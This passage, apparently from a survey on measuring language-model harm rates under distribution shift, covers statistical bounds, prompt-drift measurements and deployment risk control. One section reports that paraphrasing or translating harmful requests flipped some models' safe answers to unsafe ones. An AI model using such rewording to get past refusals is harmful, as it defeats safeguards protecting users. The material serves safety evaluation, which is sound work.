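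Suppose that 1% of test prompts are already harmful, 10% lie at distance 0.2 from the harmful region and the other 89% lie at distance 1. Moving the 10% into the harmful region requires a Wasserstein distance of 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02, so a budget of 0.02 raises the worst-case harm rate from 1% to 11%. The formula gives the same result at λ = 5, where 5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.11. The same budget can move the mean of a smooth score with L = 1 by at most 0.02.

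Half that budget would move half of the nearby prompts and bring the rate to 6%. Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.03 adds only one percentage point, because the next prompts are five times as far away. If the nearby prompts were at distance 0.02 instead of 0.2, a budget of 0.002 would be enough to bring the rate to 11%.

The TV and KL limits require only the test rate, but the Wasserstein limit requires knowing where the harmful region lies, which no finite test can fully establish. If an evaluator searches for harmful rewordings of a prompt and finds one at distance 0.2, the harmful region is at most 0.2 away. But the search may have missed a closer one, in which case the calculated limit would be too low. For the same reason, a test that finds no harm doesn't guarantee a low rate after a small shift.

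If the judge applies a threshold to a graded score, the evaluator can work with the observed scores instead of the unknown region. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses an inequality that applies when the scores have a density of at most D, which limits how tightly they can cluster around any value. The share of scores above any threshold then differs between test and deployment by at most √(2Dw), where w is the W₁ distance between the two sets of scores.

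The square root comes from moving the scores nearest the threshold first. If the density is D, the scores within u below the threshold make up a share Du of the total, and moving them up to it adds Du²/2 to the Wasserstein distance. Setting this amount equal to w gives a share of √(2Dw). For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, D is 1, so at a distance of 0.02 the share above the threshold can change by up to 20 percentage points. To keep the change within one percentage point, the distance would have to be at most 0.00005.

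### How much rewording changes in practice

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful requests to five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at temperature 0. Each request came in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. When the researchers repeated the original wording five times on two of the models, no safe answer became unsafe, so the flips came from the rewording, not chance. Among harmless prompts, 6% to 18% got an answer in the original form and a refusal in at least one other form.

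The averages moved much less, because many flips cancelled out. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the original requests and to between 6.5% and 14.3% of the requests in each of the other forms. Yet 27.8% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one of the five forms. A worst-case calculation using the most harmful form of each request would give this 27.8%. Ordinary users don't choose their wording that way, although an attacker might.

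An ordinary change of wording can still move the average. Translating all the requests into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate from 7.6% to 13.5%, because 24 responses changed from safe to unsafe and only 2 changed the other way.

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), milder rewording produced no statistically reliable shift in the average choices of the four tested models. The models faced dilemmas in which they had to choose whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. A language model reworded the dilemmas, and 262 of the new versions passed a check by two judge models. The rewording instructions fixed the facts, the numbers and even the order of the options, so this result applies only to very small changes.

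### Measuring distance between outcomes

An evaluator can also measure distance between outcomes instead of prompts. With 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, two outcomes are 0 apart if they agree and 1 apart if they differ. The average distance in a coupling is then the probability that the paired outcomes differ. If the harm rate is p in the test and q in deployment, the best coupling pairs harm with harm as often as possible and leaves a mismatch of |q − p|. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so

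W₁ = W₂² = |q − p|

This is also the TV distance between the two sets of outcomes. W₁ between prompts turns into TV in the same way if any two different prompts count as 1 apart, however similar they are. The contrast between replacing a few prompts and changing every prompt slightly therefore depends on how the evaluator measures distance. For the worked example, with a test harm rate of 1%, a radius of 0.02 can mean very different things:

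| Distance with a limit of 0.02 | Worst-case harm rate |
|---|---|
| W₁ between prompts | 11% |
| W₂ between prompts | 2% |
| TV between prompts | 3% |
| W₁ between outcomes | 3% |
| W₂ between outcomes | 1.04% |

W₂ between prompts gives only 2% because it limits the mean squared distance that prompts move to the squared radius, 0.0004. Moving a prompt by 0.2 is a squared distance of 0.04, so at most 1% of the prompts can move that far.

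A safety claim about "Wasserstein shifts of up to 0.02" is incomplete unless it specifies the order (W₁ or W₂) and which distributions are being compared. Theorems about which estimator is minimax optimal need the same details, because a result for W₁ shifts in the observed values becomes a result about TV when those values are yes/no. A limit on the distance between outcome distributions also covers changes in the model's behaviour, but it is close to circular, because for yes/no harm outcomes, assuming W₁ is at most 0.02 is the same as assuming the harm rate changes by at most two percentage points.

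### Small changes to every prompt, plus a few replacements

In a real deployment, most users may reword familiar requests while a few ask for something entirely new. A W₁ ball can contain such a shift, but the new requests may use up most of the budget because they lie so far from the test. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, give the two kinds of change separate limits. Their Lévy–Prokhorov ball contains Q if some coupling satisfies

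Pr(d(X, Y) > ε) ≤ ρ

Aolaritei and colleagues prove that one can construct any such Q by moving each prompt by up to ε and then replacing up to a share ρ of the prompts with any others. Setting ε to zero gives the TV ball, and setting ρ to zero gives a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits the longest move instead of the average one.

In the worked example, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1% give a worst-case harm rate of 2%. No harmless prompt is close enough to reach the harmful region, so only the replacements raise the rate, by one percentage point. With ε = 0.2, all the nearby prompts can reach the region, and the worst-case rate jumps to 12%.

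Embeddings can have thousands of dimensions, which makes these shifts hard to handle directly, but Aolaritei and colleagues show that it is enough to look at one-dimensional scores. If a score changes by at most k per unit of distance, any shift in prompts within the limits ε and ρ produces a shift in scores within the limits kε and ρ. Suppose the judge counts a response as harmful when its score is above a threshold t. Then

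deployed harm rate ≤ share of test scores above (t − kε) + ρ

The evaluator only has to lower the threshold, recount the existing test results and add ρ. If 1% of test scores are above the threshold of 0.5 and 3% are above 0.4, then kε = 0.1 and ρ = 1% give a limit of 3% + 1% = 4%. Unlike the W₁ calculation, this requires no map of the harmful region, but it does require a value for k, which raises the same difficulty as finding L.

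Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers, using conformal prediction, a technique that gives each image a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. They added noise to every image and swapped a small share of the labels. Standard conformal prediction fell below 90%, while the robust version stayed above it. Estimating k from the data gave a very loose limit, so they set k to 2 by hand. The experiment therefore supports the method in practice but does not establish that its assumptions held. They also tested the method on wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, and it reached 90% for a range of ε and ρ values. They found those values using the new photographs' labels, which an evaluator would not have before deployment.

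Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, chose ε and ρ to suit the mildest of five levels of image corruption. Their most reliable method kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels but not at the higher ones. Another version added an extra margin to the scores to allow for sampling error, and it often gave useless results. In 34% of trials with mild motion blur, the margin pushed the threshold past the highest possible score, so the method returned all 1,000 labels. The same problem can occur with harm scores between 0 and 1. If the threshold is 0.5 and kε is greater than 0.5, every test response counts as potentially harmful, and the upper bound on the harm rate is 100%.

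## Can anyone know how large the shift is?

Every limit on the deployed harm rate so far assumes that the shift is at most some value r. That assumption can't be derived from the mathematics, so an evaluator needs separate evidence for it. The limit depends heavily on r. With a test rate of 0.5%, raising the TV radius from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the upper limit from 1.5% to 5.5%.

The evidence available about the shift depends on what data the evaluator has seen from Q. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by whether there is labelled data, unlabelled data or no data from the new distribution. It stresses that some assumption about the type and degree of shift is always necessary, because no model can cope with data that bears no resemblance to earlier data.

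### Before release

Before release there are no deployment prompts, so the radius has to be forecast. The best evidence for it is usually the traffic of earlier models. Suppose a developer measures the distance from the test set to each of the last 12 months of traffic and uses the largest as the radius. If the coming month does not differ systematically from the other 12, each of the 13 is equally likely to be the furthest from the test set. The coming month then has a 1 in 13 chance, or about 8%, of falling outside the radius.

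This argument is reasonable for a routine update but much weaker for a release that adds a new capability or lowers the price, since either can attract users unlike the existing ones. A company launching its first product has no earlier months to measure, and evaluators outside a company can rarely see its traffic. The argument also requires that the developer can measure the 12 distances, which is difficult for text.

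### Estimating total variation with a classifier

Comparing the prompts in two samples directly doesn't show how large the shift is. Nearly every long prompt is unique, so the samples share almost no prompts, and the TV distance between them is close to 1 even when both come from the same distribution.

The usual workaround is to train a classifier to tell test prompts from deployment prompts, and then measure its accuracy on new prompts, half from each source. Let S be the set of prompts that the classifier labels "deployment". Its accuracy is

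a = ½ [1 − P(S)] + ½ Q(S) = ½ + ½ [Q(S) − P(S)]

By definition, the TV distance is at least Q(S) − P(S), so

TV(P, Q) ≥ 2a − 1

If the accuracy is 60%, TV is at least 0.2. In the running example, a classifier that recognised harmful intent perfectly would label half of the test prompts and 99.5% of the deployment prompts correctly. Its accuracy would be 74.75%, which gives a lower bound of 0.495, equal to the true TV distance.

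Most classifiers don't reach the lowest possible error rate, so they underestimate the shift. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that the estimate is too low by exactly twice the gap between the classifier's error rate and the lowest possible one. Nobody knows the lowest possible error rate for real prompts, so nobody knows how far off the estimate is.

Sampling error lowers the provable distance further. If the classifier gets 600 of 1,000 new prompts right, the lower 95% limit on its accuracy is about 57.5%, and the provable TV distance falls from 0.2 to 0.15. Michel and Näf (2020) develop more careful limits of this kind in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*. They argue that testing only whether two distributions differ is often uninformative, because two real distributions are rarely identical.

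A lower limit can show that an assumed radius is too small. If a safety case assumes a TV distance of at most 0.05 and a classifier proves that it is at least 0.15, the assumption is wrong. But a safety guarantee needs an upper limit, and a classifier that does no better than chance doesn't provide one, because it may have missed a difference between P and Q even if they look alike.

A better classifier can't always solve this. Suppose P is spread evenly over a trillion prompts, and Q is spread evenly over a random half of them. The TV distance is 0.5. In samples of 1,000 prompts from each, the chance that any prompt appears twice is only a few in a million, and without a repeat the samples look just as they would if P and Q were identical. Real prompts have far more structure, so classifiers often detect shifts, but the example shows that samples of this size can't give a useful upper limit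 on TV that holds for all distributions.

KL divergence is no easier to bound. Pinsker's inequality converts a lower bound on TV into a lower bound on KL, which in the running example is 0.49 nats against a true value of 0.66. No finite sample can give an upper bound on KL without further assumptions, because KL(Q||P) is infinite if deployment includes even one rare kind of prompt that the test could never produce.

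### Estimating Wasserstein distance in high dimensions

Wasserstein distance has one advantage here, because samples do give an upper limit on it. On average, the W₁ distance between two samples is at least as large as the distance between the distributions they come from. It also varies little from sample to sample, since replacing one of n prompts changes it by at most D/n, where D is the largest possible distance between two prompts. With n prompts from each distribution, it follows that, with 95% confidence,

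W₁(P, Q) ≤ W₁ between the samples + D √(log(20)/n)

For 1,000 prompts from each, the extra term is about 5% of D. But the distance between the samples can be very large even when there is no shift.

An ordinary average doesn't have this problem. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) explains that the mean squared error of an average of bounded vectors falls in proportion to 1/n, however many dimensions the vectors have. The Wasserstein distance between a sample and its source shrinks exponentially more slowly as dimensions are added. For distributions with a density in d dimensions, *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) gives a lower limit on the expected distance proportional to n^(−1/d). The distance shrinks this slowly because the number of small balls needed to cover the space grows exponentially with d. When there are fewer prompts than balls, most regions contain no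 sampled prompt, and the probability in those regions has to be moved to sampled prompts elsewhere.

At that rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as many prompts, or about 1,000 times as many in 10 dimensions and 10³⁰ times as many in 100. As an extreme case, suppose embeddings are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions. Two samples of 1,000 prompts from the same distribution would be at least 1.3 apart, although the true distance is zero and the largest possible distance is 2. By comparison, the radii in the Wasserstein examples above were around 0.02.

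Real prompts are spread unevenly. If they fell into a limited number of tight clusters, the error in W₁ would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the dimension. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that the rate can also change radically as the sample grows, so the error may fall quickly over the first thousand prompts and more slowly after that. A simple check is to split one sample at random and measure the distance between the halves. If that distance is about as large as the distance between test and deployment samples of the same size, the measurement gives no evidence of a shift, and the upper limit will still be large.

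Some other distances are much easier to estimate. *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples* (2025) mentions the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between the two distributions' averages in a space of features. But a small discrepancy limits the change in a harm rate only if the features can reproduce h(x), the chance of harm on prompt x, and there is no general reason to expect that they can.

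### What embeddings leave out

Evaluators can estimate the shift more easily by sorting prompts into topics or clusters and comparing their shares in the test and in deployment, but this can miss important changes within a topic. Suppose every topic has the same share in both, and chemistry makes up 10% of prompts. In the test, 1% of the chemistry prompts ask how to make something dangerous, and in deployment 20% do. If the model answers half of these requests harmfully and causes no other harm, its harm rate rises from 0.05% to 1%, but the measured shift is zero because the topic shares haven't changed.

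The data processing inequality implies that grouping prompts cannot increase TV or KL, so any value measured on topics, clusters or embeddings is at most the value for the prompts themselves. A limit on the grouped distance would be enough to bound the change in the rate if h(x) were the same for all prompts in a group. An evaluator can partly check this by testing several prompts from each group, though rare dangerous requests are easy to miss.

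### How much real prompts change

Seegmiller and Preum, in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used a framework they called LENS to measure how real prompts change. Their data came from WildChat, a collection of about a million messages that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. They took the first message of each English conversation and built 192 pairs, each matching new prompts with older or different ones: 64 across time, 56 across user groups and 72 across places such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

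The main measure, MAUVE, embeds the prompts, sorts the embeddings into clusters and uses information divergences to compare how each set's prompts are distributed across the clusters. A score of 1 means the two sets look the same, and scores near 0 mean they hardly overlap. Each comparison used 1,000 prompts from each set.

Seegmiller and Preum also fine-tuned three small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 sets of prompts and responses, making 81 models. They compared each one with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data that included the new kind of prompt. GPT-4o judged which of the two gave the better response to the new prompts.

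| Prompts compared | Average MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | | |
| Different times | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The study's headline figure, a 73% average loss, averages the three loss rates and means that the models lost 73% of these head-to-head comparisons, not that their quality fell by 73%. A model with no disadvantage would lose about as often as it won, so the effect of time alone was modest, with 44% losses against 37% wins. The judge compared the general quality of responses, and the study measured neither refusals nor harm. Frontier models may also be less sensitive to such shifts because their training is far more varied.

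The MAUVE scores are more useful than the loss rates for an evaluator choosing a radius. They show that ordinary traffic can change a lot within about a year, and that the gap grows with the time between samples. Later prompts tended to be longer and more structured, and heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly. The very low score across places may partly reflect language, since one of the Paris prompts the researchers print is in French, despite the restriction to English.

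But a MAUVE score of 0.54 can't be put into the TV, KL or Wasserstein formulas, because it summarizes divergences between clusters. The choice of measure also matters. Perplexity, which reflects how well a fine-tuned model predicts the new prompts, was much closer to its value for random samples than MAUVE was to its own.

A larger measured shift also did not always go with a larger loss. User groups were slightly more similar than time periods by MAUVE, yet the models lost twice as often across user groups. The study's design may explain some of this difference, because the oracle's training data in the time comparisons covered both the earlier months and the new one, so the two models had learned from similar prompts. In the user-group comparisons, they had learned from different people. Even so, the results give little reason to expect one distance measure to predict the loss from every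 kind of shift.

It is often better to use a sample of deployment prompts to estimate the rate under Q directly than to measure distance. The evaluator can run the model on the sample and have a judge label the responses, which leaves only sampling and judging errors. OpenAI's replays of past conversations take this approach. A radius is mainly useful when no such sample exists, but nobody can measure the radius without one.

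### How small a shift would be enough?

Namkoong and colleagues calculate kl(y||p), the smallest shift that could raise the rate to y, the highest tolerable level, so they don't have to choose a radius. They compare this to how researchers defended the finding that smoking causes lung cancer, by arguing that a hidden factor could explain the link only if it were unrealistically strong.

Safety rates are rarely so secure. If a model does harm on 0.1% of test prompts and the developer could tolerate 1%, the answer is

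0.01 log(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats

A topic that grows from 10% to about 15% of all prompts produces a divergence of the same size. Such a change would be unremarkable and would usually leave the harm rate unchanged. The calculation shows only that a shift of this size could raise the rate tenfold if it favoured exactly the prompts on which the model fails. The shift in the running example is 0.66 nats, nearly 50 times as large, yet it lowers the harm rate.

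The test rate is also uncertain. Zero harms in 3,000 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.1% on p, which supports the figure of 0.014 nats, but with only 520 prompts the limit rises to 0.57%, which supports only 0.0013 nats.

For a graded cost R, Namkoong and colleagues estimate the smallest shift from

max over λ of { λy − log E[exp(λR)] }

replacing the expectation with an average over the test cases. They prove that this simple estimator is close to minimax optimal for a class of costs with no upper limit, whose tails resemble those of a gamma distribution. The typical error shrinks in proportion to n raised to the power

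−min(½, α/(σy))

up to logarithmic factors. Here σ is the rate at which very high costs become rarer, and α, between ½ and 1, describes the shape of the distribution. If the tolerable cost y is low enough, the error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n. For higher values of y, progress is slower. When α/(σy) is ¼, for instance, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. If σ is unknown, no estimator can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/log n, and going from a thousand cases to a million would only halve it.

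Estimation is this hard because exp(λR) gives far more weight to the largest values of R, so the result depends on a few extreme cases that the sample may not contain. Harm labels and scores between 0 and 1 have an upper limit, so the estimation error eventually shrinks at the usual rate. The slower rates matter for quantities without such a limit, such as financial losses.

Namkoong and colleagues also tested whether their measure identifies robust systems. In a simulated queue, a scheduling policy trained by reinforcement learning had a slightly lower average cost than a simple rule (1,869 against 1,904). By their measure, however, the simple rule could withstand a slightly larger shift before exceeding the cost limit (0.236 nats against 0.225). The simple rule did hold up better when they simulated five changes in how quickly jobs arrived or were completed.

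For yes/no harm labels, the measure can't detect such a difference, because kl(y||p) depends on the model only through p. It falls as p rises towards y, so it ranks models exactly as their test rates do. The rival model in the running example looked safer in the test but did more harm in deployment, and this measure would wrongly rank it as more robust.

The method can be more useful when an evaluator applies it to average rates within groups, as Namkoong and colleagues did in a study of health survey data. They allowed the mix of ten characteristics, such as employment and years of education, to change, and held everything else fixed given those characteristics. In the running example, no mix of the two groups could raise the harm rate above 2%, as long as the rates within the groups stay the same.

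### What recent certificates cover

Some recent work offers formal certificates for language models, but these do not show how large the shift between test and deployment prompts is. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies the error rate of judge models that label responses as safe or unsafe. A PAC-Bayes guarantee gives an upper limit on the true error rate, calculated from the error rate on a sample and a penalty for the complexity of what the model has learned. Lamb and colleagues keep the penalty small by fine-tuning very few parameters and compressing them, in one configuration to 80 bits. On BeaverTails, a dataset with about 300,000 examples, the certified upper limit for their most compressed judges was 17% to 23%, depending on the model.

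The guarantee assumes that the certification sample and the deployment cases come from the same distribution. That distribution can include jailbreaks, which make up one of the four datasets. But the certificate no longer applies if the prompt mix, the system prompt, the model that writes the responses or its sampling settings change. The evaluator can then either compute a new certificate from new labelled data or add a TV radius to the certified error rate. If only the prompts shift, by at most 0.05 in TV distance, a certificate of 17% becomes 22%, but someone still has to justify the 0.05.

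In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound h(x), the chance that a model responds harmfully, for one fixed prompt x, so they don't need the prompt distribution. One method is to sample many responses and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. In their example, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 found no harmful responses, so the lower limit was zero, while sampling at 1.0 found four.

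Their main method searches for harmful responses and adds up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the total for the harmful responses found so far is a lower bound on the true chance of harm. The search steers the model towards harmful text, but the calculation uses the original model's probabilities, so the bound is still valid if the search is poor, though it will be lower. The bound relies on the harm detector's labels, and it counts a response as harmful once a harmful passage appears, whatever follows.

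A bound for one prompt still holds when the prompt mix changes. But the rate under Q is an average over all prompts, so a bound for one prompt constrains it very little unless that prompt is common. The new lower bounds can prove that a model is capable of harm, but a safety claim needs upper bounds for a great many prompts.

### Controlling risk during deployment

Another kind of guarantee uses feedback from deployment. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider specialised models, such as a hospital's medical assistant, whose operator can automatically check every answer. The system releases an answer only if its confidence score passes a threshold. The goal is to keep the share of failures among released answers within a set limit, such as 5%, at every point during deployment.

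For each of several thresholds, the method keeps a running score that works like a gambler's wealth. The wealth starts at 1. Each correct answer that passes the threshold raises it a little, and each failure among those answers lowers it sharply. Suppose the budget is 5% and the bet is 0.5. A correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. If the true failure rate stays at 5% or more, the wealth can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

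A wealth of 20 is therefore good evidence that the threshold is safe. Reaching it takes 122 correct answers in a row, and each failure cancels the gain from about 26 correct answers. The required wealth is higher when the system tests several thresholds, to account for the additional tests. The system uses the most permissive threshold that has passed.

Khosravi and Huo tested ten methods on 16 combinations of question order and failure budget, with ten runs of each. They reordered questions from MedQA, a medical exam, and GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, for example by putting easy questions before hard ones. These are artificial shifts within a benchmark, and one of the four MedQA orders was random. A run counted as a violation if the share of failures among released answers exceeded the budget at any time after an initial period.

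| Method | Runs with a violation (of 160) | Combinations with no answers released (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 36 | 9 |
| Learn Then Test | 40 | 10 |
| Nonexchangeable conformal prediction | 99 | 0 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 | 0 |
| Release every answer | 160 | 0 |

Conformal risk control and Learn Then Test choose a threshold from earlier data and keep it, which is safe only if the later questions resemble the earlier ones. On the shifted MedQA questions with a 20% budget, Learn Then Test exceeded the budget in all ten runs, and its worst average failure rate was nearly 32%. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts during deployment, but it guarantees only a long-run average, so many of its violations don't break that guarantee.

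The new method's perfect record is less impressive because it released nothing in 9 of the 16 combinations. Khosravi and Huo consider this correct when no threshold is safe. They found no safe threshold for MedQA at budgets of 5% and 10%, even without a shift, which probably explains eight of the nine cases. But in their abstract they describe the method as "non-refusing" on every combination, which their results contradict.

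They also ran five experiments while retraining the model throughout the test, so that its behaviour changed as well. The method had no violations and released at least half of the answers, but the budgets were generous, from 15% to 40%. In the maths experiment, which had a 40% budget, the failure rate among released answers reached 57.7% at one point. This didn't count as a violation because the theorem allows a margin that starts wide and narrows as the system releases more answers.

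Unlike a radius fixed in advance, feedback lets the operator respond to whatever prompts arrive without knowing how far they are from the test prompts. But it provides no forecast before release and needs reliable labels on real outputs. Khosravi and Huo's version checks even the answers it withholds. When they checked a random 10% of answers instead, the first threshold took about ten times as long to pass, and 6 of 20 runs had violations, compared with 1 of 20 with full checking.

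The method also assumes that the shift will not make an approved threshold unsafe before the next reset, or will worsen its failure rate by no more than an amount the operator states in advance. A sudden change can break this assumption, just as it can move Q outside a fixed radius. Frequent resets limit the damage, but after each one the system needs roughly 100 to 400 answers to approve its thresholds again.

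Feedback works best for failures that are common and tolerable in small numbers. With a budget of 0.1% and the same bet of 0.5, the wealth grows by only 0.05% per harmless answer, so a single threshold passes only after about 6,000 harmless answers in a row. One failure halves the wealth, and recovering takes about 1,400 more harmless answers.

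## When does a plain average beat a robust one?

After choosing a radius, even an uncertain one, an evaluator still has to choose an estimator. The plain average gives every test result equal weight, including extreme ones, while robust averages limit the influence of extremes. The best known robust averages are the median, or middle value; the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest values and averages the rest; and the median of means, which splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages.

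When deployment prompts differ from test prompts, whether a plain or a robust average is safer depends on the kind of shift and the kind of data. For rare yes/no harms, robust averages do much worse than plain ones.

### A few arbitrary observations

Robust statistics grew largely out of a model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Suppose the evaluator wants to know the centre of a distribution Q, but draws data from the mixture

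(1 − ε)Q + εH

where H can be any distribution at all. On average, a share ε of the observations comes from H, and the evaluator can't tell which ones. In a safety test, these might be corrupted log entries, or prompts that have nothing to do with the product.

Suppose that 101 faulty responses each cost an operator about $10 to fix, and a clerk records one of those costs as $1 million. The mean jumps from about $10 to about $9,900, while the median stays at about $10. An estimator's breakdown point is the share of bad data it can tolerate before its error can become arbitrarily large. The mean's breakdown point is zero, because a single bad value can move it any distance if the values have no upper limit. The median's is one half, and a trimmed mean's is the share cut from each end.

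Outliers still shift the median a little. If Q is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of the data lie far out on one side, the median moves by about 0.07, however many observations the evaluator collects. The same outliers can move the mean by any amount.

Huber's model, like a bound on total variation, allows large changes to a few observations. Its mixture is always within ε of Q in total variation.

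### A small change to every observation

Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, study the opposite situation, in which every observation can move, but only a little. In their example, several hospitals use different imaging techniques, so every tissue image from one hospital looks slightly different from those of another, and none need be an outlier. They measure such shifts in Wasserstein-2 distance, the root-mean-square distance that the values have to move.

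In their set-up, the evaluator wants to estimate the mean θ of a clean distribution but sees only shifted data. For a safety test, the clean distribution is the distribution of scores in deployment, and the shifted data are the test scores. The clean distribution belongs to a location family, which means that its shape is fixed but its centre can be anywhere. The evaluator needn't know the shape, but the distribution's variance is at most σ².

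Chao and Dobriban prove that, under squared error, the sample mean is exactly minimax optimal for three kinds of shift. This holds for every radius ε and every sample size n, except that the independent case requires n to be at least 2. In one dimension, the smallest possible worst-case errors are as follows.

| Kind of shift | What can change | Worst-case mean squared error | With n = 400, σ = 1, ε = 0.1 |
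|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | σ²/n | 0.0025 |
| Constant | Every value moves by the same amount, at most ε | ε² + σ²/n | 0.0125 |
| Independent | Values come independently from one shifted distribution within ε of the clean one | ε² + σ²/(n − 1) if ε > σ/(n − 1), otherwise (ε + σ)²/n | about 0.0125 |
| Joint | Values can move in a coordinated way, with each one's distribution within ε | (ε + σ/√n)² | 0.0225 |

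The worst joint shift moves every value in the direction in which the clean sample mean already errs. With these numbers, each value moves by twice that error, which triples the mean's error and raises its square from 0.0025 to 0.0225. Such a shift takes coordination, because each move depends on all the other values. It might arise if a team adjusted the whole test after seeing a first set of results. If people write the test prompts separately, the independent case is probably more realistic.

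In the independent case, the worst shift at very small radii stretches the values away from θ, which makes the mean noisier. At larger radii, it pushes nearly all the values in the same direction, which biases the mean. With 400 observations, the change comes at a radius of about 0.0025, so at 0.1 almost all the error the shift adds is bias.

The mean works well here because outliers add a lot to the Wasserstein-2 distance. A radius of 0.1 limits the mean squared move to 0.01. If only 1% of the values move, each can move by 1, which changes the mean by 0.01. Moving every value by 0.1 instead changes the mean by 0.1. The shift that changes the mean most therefore contains no outliers that a robust average could remove.

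The median would do slightly worse than the mean. A constant shift moves both equally, and for normal data the median has more sampling error. In the example, its mean squared error would be about 0.0139, compared with 0.0125 for the mean.

### Why no other estimator does better

The proof has to show that the sample mean never exceeds these errors and that no other rule can guarantee less.

For the joint case, the first half follows from the triangle inequality. The shifted sample mean differs from the clean one by the average of the individual moves, which has root-mean-square size at most ε. The clean sample mean has root-mean-square error at most σ/√n around θ. The total root-mean-square error is therefore at most ε + σ/√n, and squaring this gives the formula. The independent case needs a more careful calculation because independent moves partly cancel.

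The second half uses the fact that a rule's worst-case error is never smaller than its average error over some set of problems, so it is enough to find a set on which every rule has a large average error. For a constant shift, suppose the data are normal, θ is drawn from an extremely broad distribution, and a coin flip decides whether all the values move up or down by ε. The evaluator can then estimate where the shifted centre lies but cannot tell which way it moved. The best guess is halfway between the two candidates for θ, which is the sample mean. It is off by ε either way, plus sampling error, so its mean squared error is ε² + σ²/n. Chao and Dobriban use the same kind of argument, with other shifts, for the independent and joint cases.

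Liu and Loh (2021), in *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination*, studied a related problem with shifts in Wasserstein-1 distance, mainly for normal data. They train a generative adversarial network, a pair of competing neural networks, and their estimators achieve the best possible error up to a constant factor in many settings. Chao and Dobriban need only the ordinary average to estimate means under Wasserstein-2 shifts. They also show that ordinary least squares stays exactly optimal for prediction in linear regression. Dobriban (2025), in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, describes how GPT-5 Pro helped to find the best possible error rate for estimating a probability density under Wasserstein shifts. A form of local averaging achieves this rate.

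### Optimal does not mean accurate

In the example, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 0.05 without a shift, 0.11 under a constant shift and 0.15 under a joint one. Under a joint shift, collecting 100 times as much data lowers the mean squared error from 0.0225 to 0.0110, but more data can never bring it below ε², or 0.01. At a radius of 3, the sample mean is still minimax optimal, but it can be off by three standard deviations.

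A stronger assumption about the shift can change which estimator is best. For example, if the evaluator knows that the test scores are too high by 0 to 0.1, subtracting 0.05 from the mean halves the largest possible bias.

Knowing the distribution's shape can also help, at least when the shift is tiny. Suppose the values are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 with an unknown centre. With 400 observations and no shift, the midpoint between the smallest and largest values has a mean squared error of about 0.000003, compared with 0.0002 for the sample mean. But the midpoint depends on only two observations, and a small independent or joint shift can make it inaccurate. Chao and Dobriban show that once the radius exceeds roughly 1/√n, the sample mean is again as good as any rule, up to a constant factor.

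One practical advantage of the sample mean is that the evaluator can compute it without knowing the radius ε. The evaluator needs ε only to work out how large the error might be.

### Yes/no outcomes

The theorem doesn't cover refusal, harm or attack success rates, because they average yes/no outcomes, which are not a location family. Shifting a set of zeros and ones by 0.1 produces the values 0.1 and 1.1, which no judge assigns. The variance of a yes/no outcome, p(1 − p), also changes with its mean, whereas shifting the mean of a location family leaves its variance unchanged. This limit is easy to miss because the same researchers work on both estimation and jailbreaks. *Adversarial Robustness for Estimation and Alignment* (2024), a dissertation, covers estimation under Wasserstein shifts, automated jailbreaks and a benchmark called JailbreakBench.

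The formulas give misleading numbers when applied to yes/no data. If the test and deployment distributions of yes/no outcomes are within a Wasserstein-2 distance of 0.1, the deployed rate is within 0.1², or one percentage point, of the test rate. The formula for a constant shift would give a possible bias of ten points.

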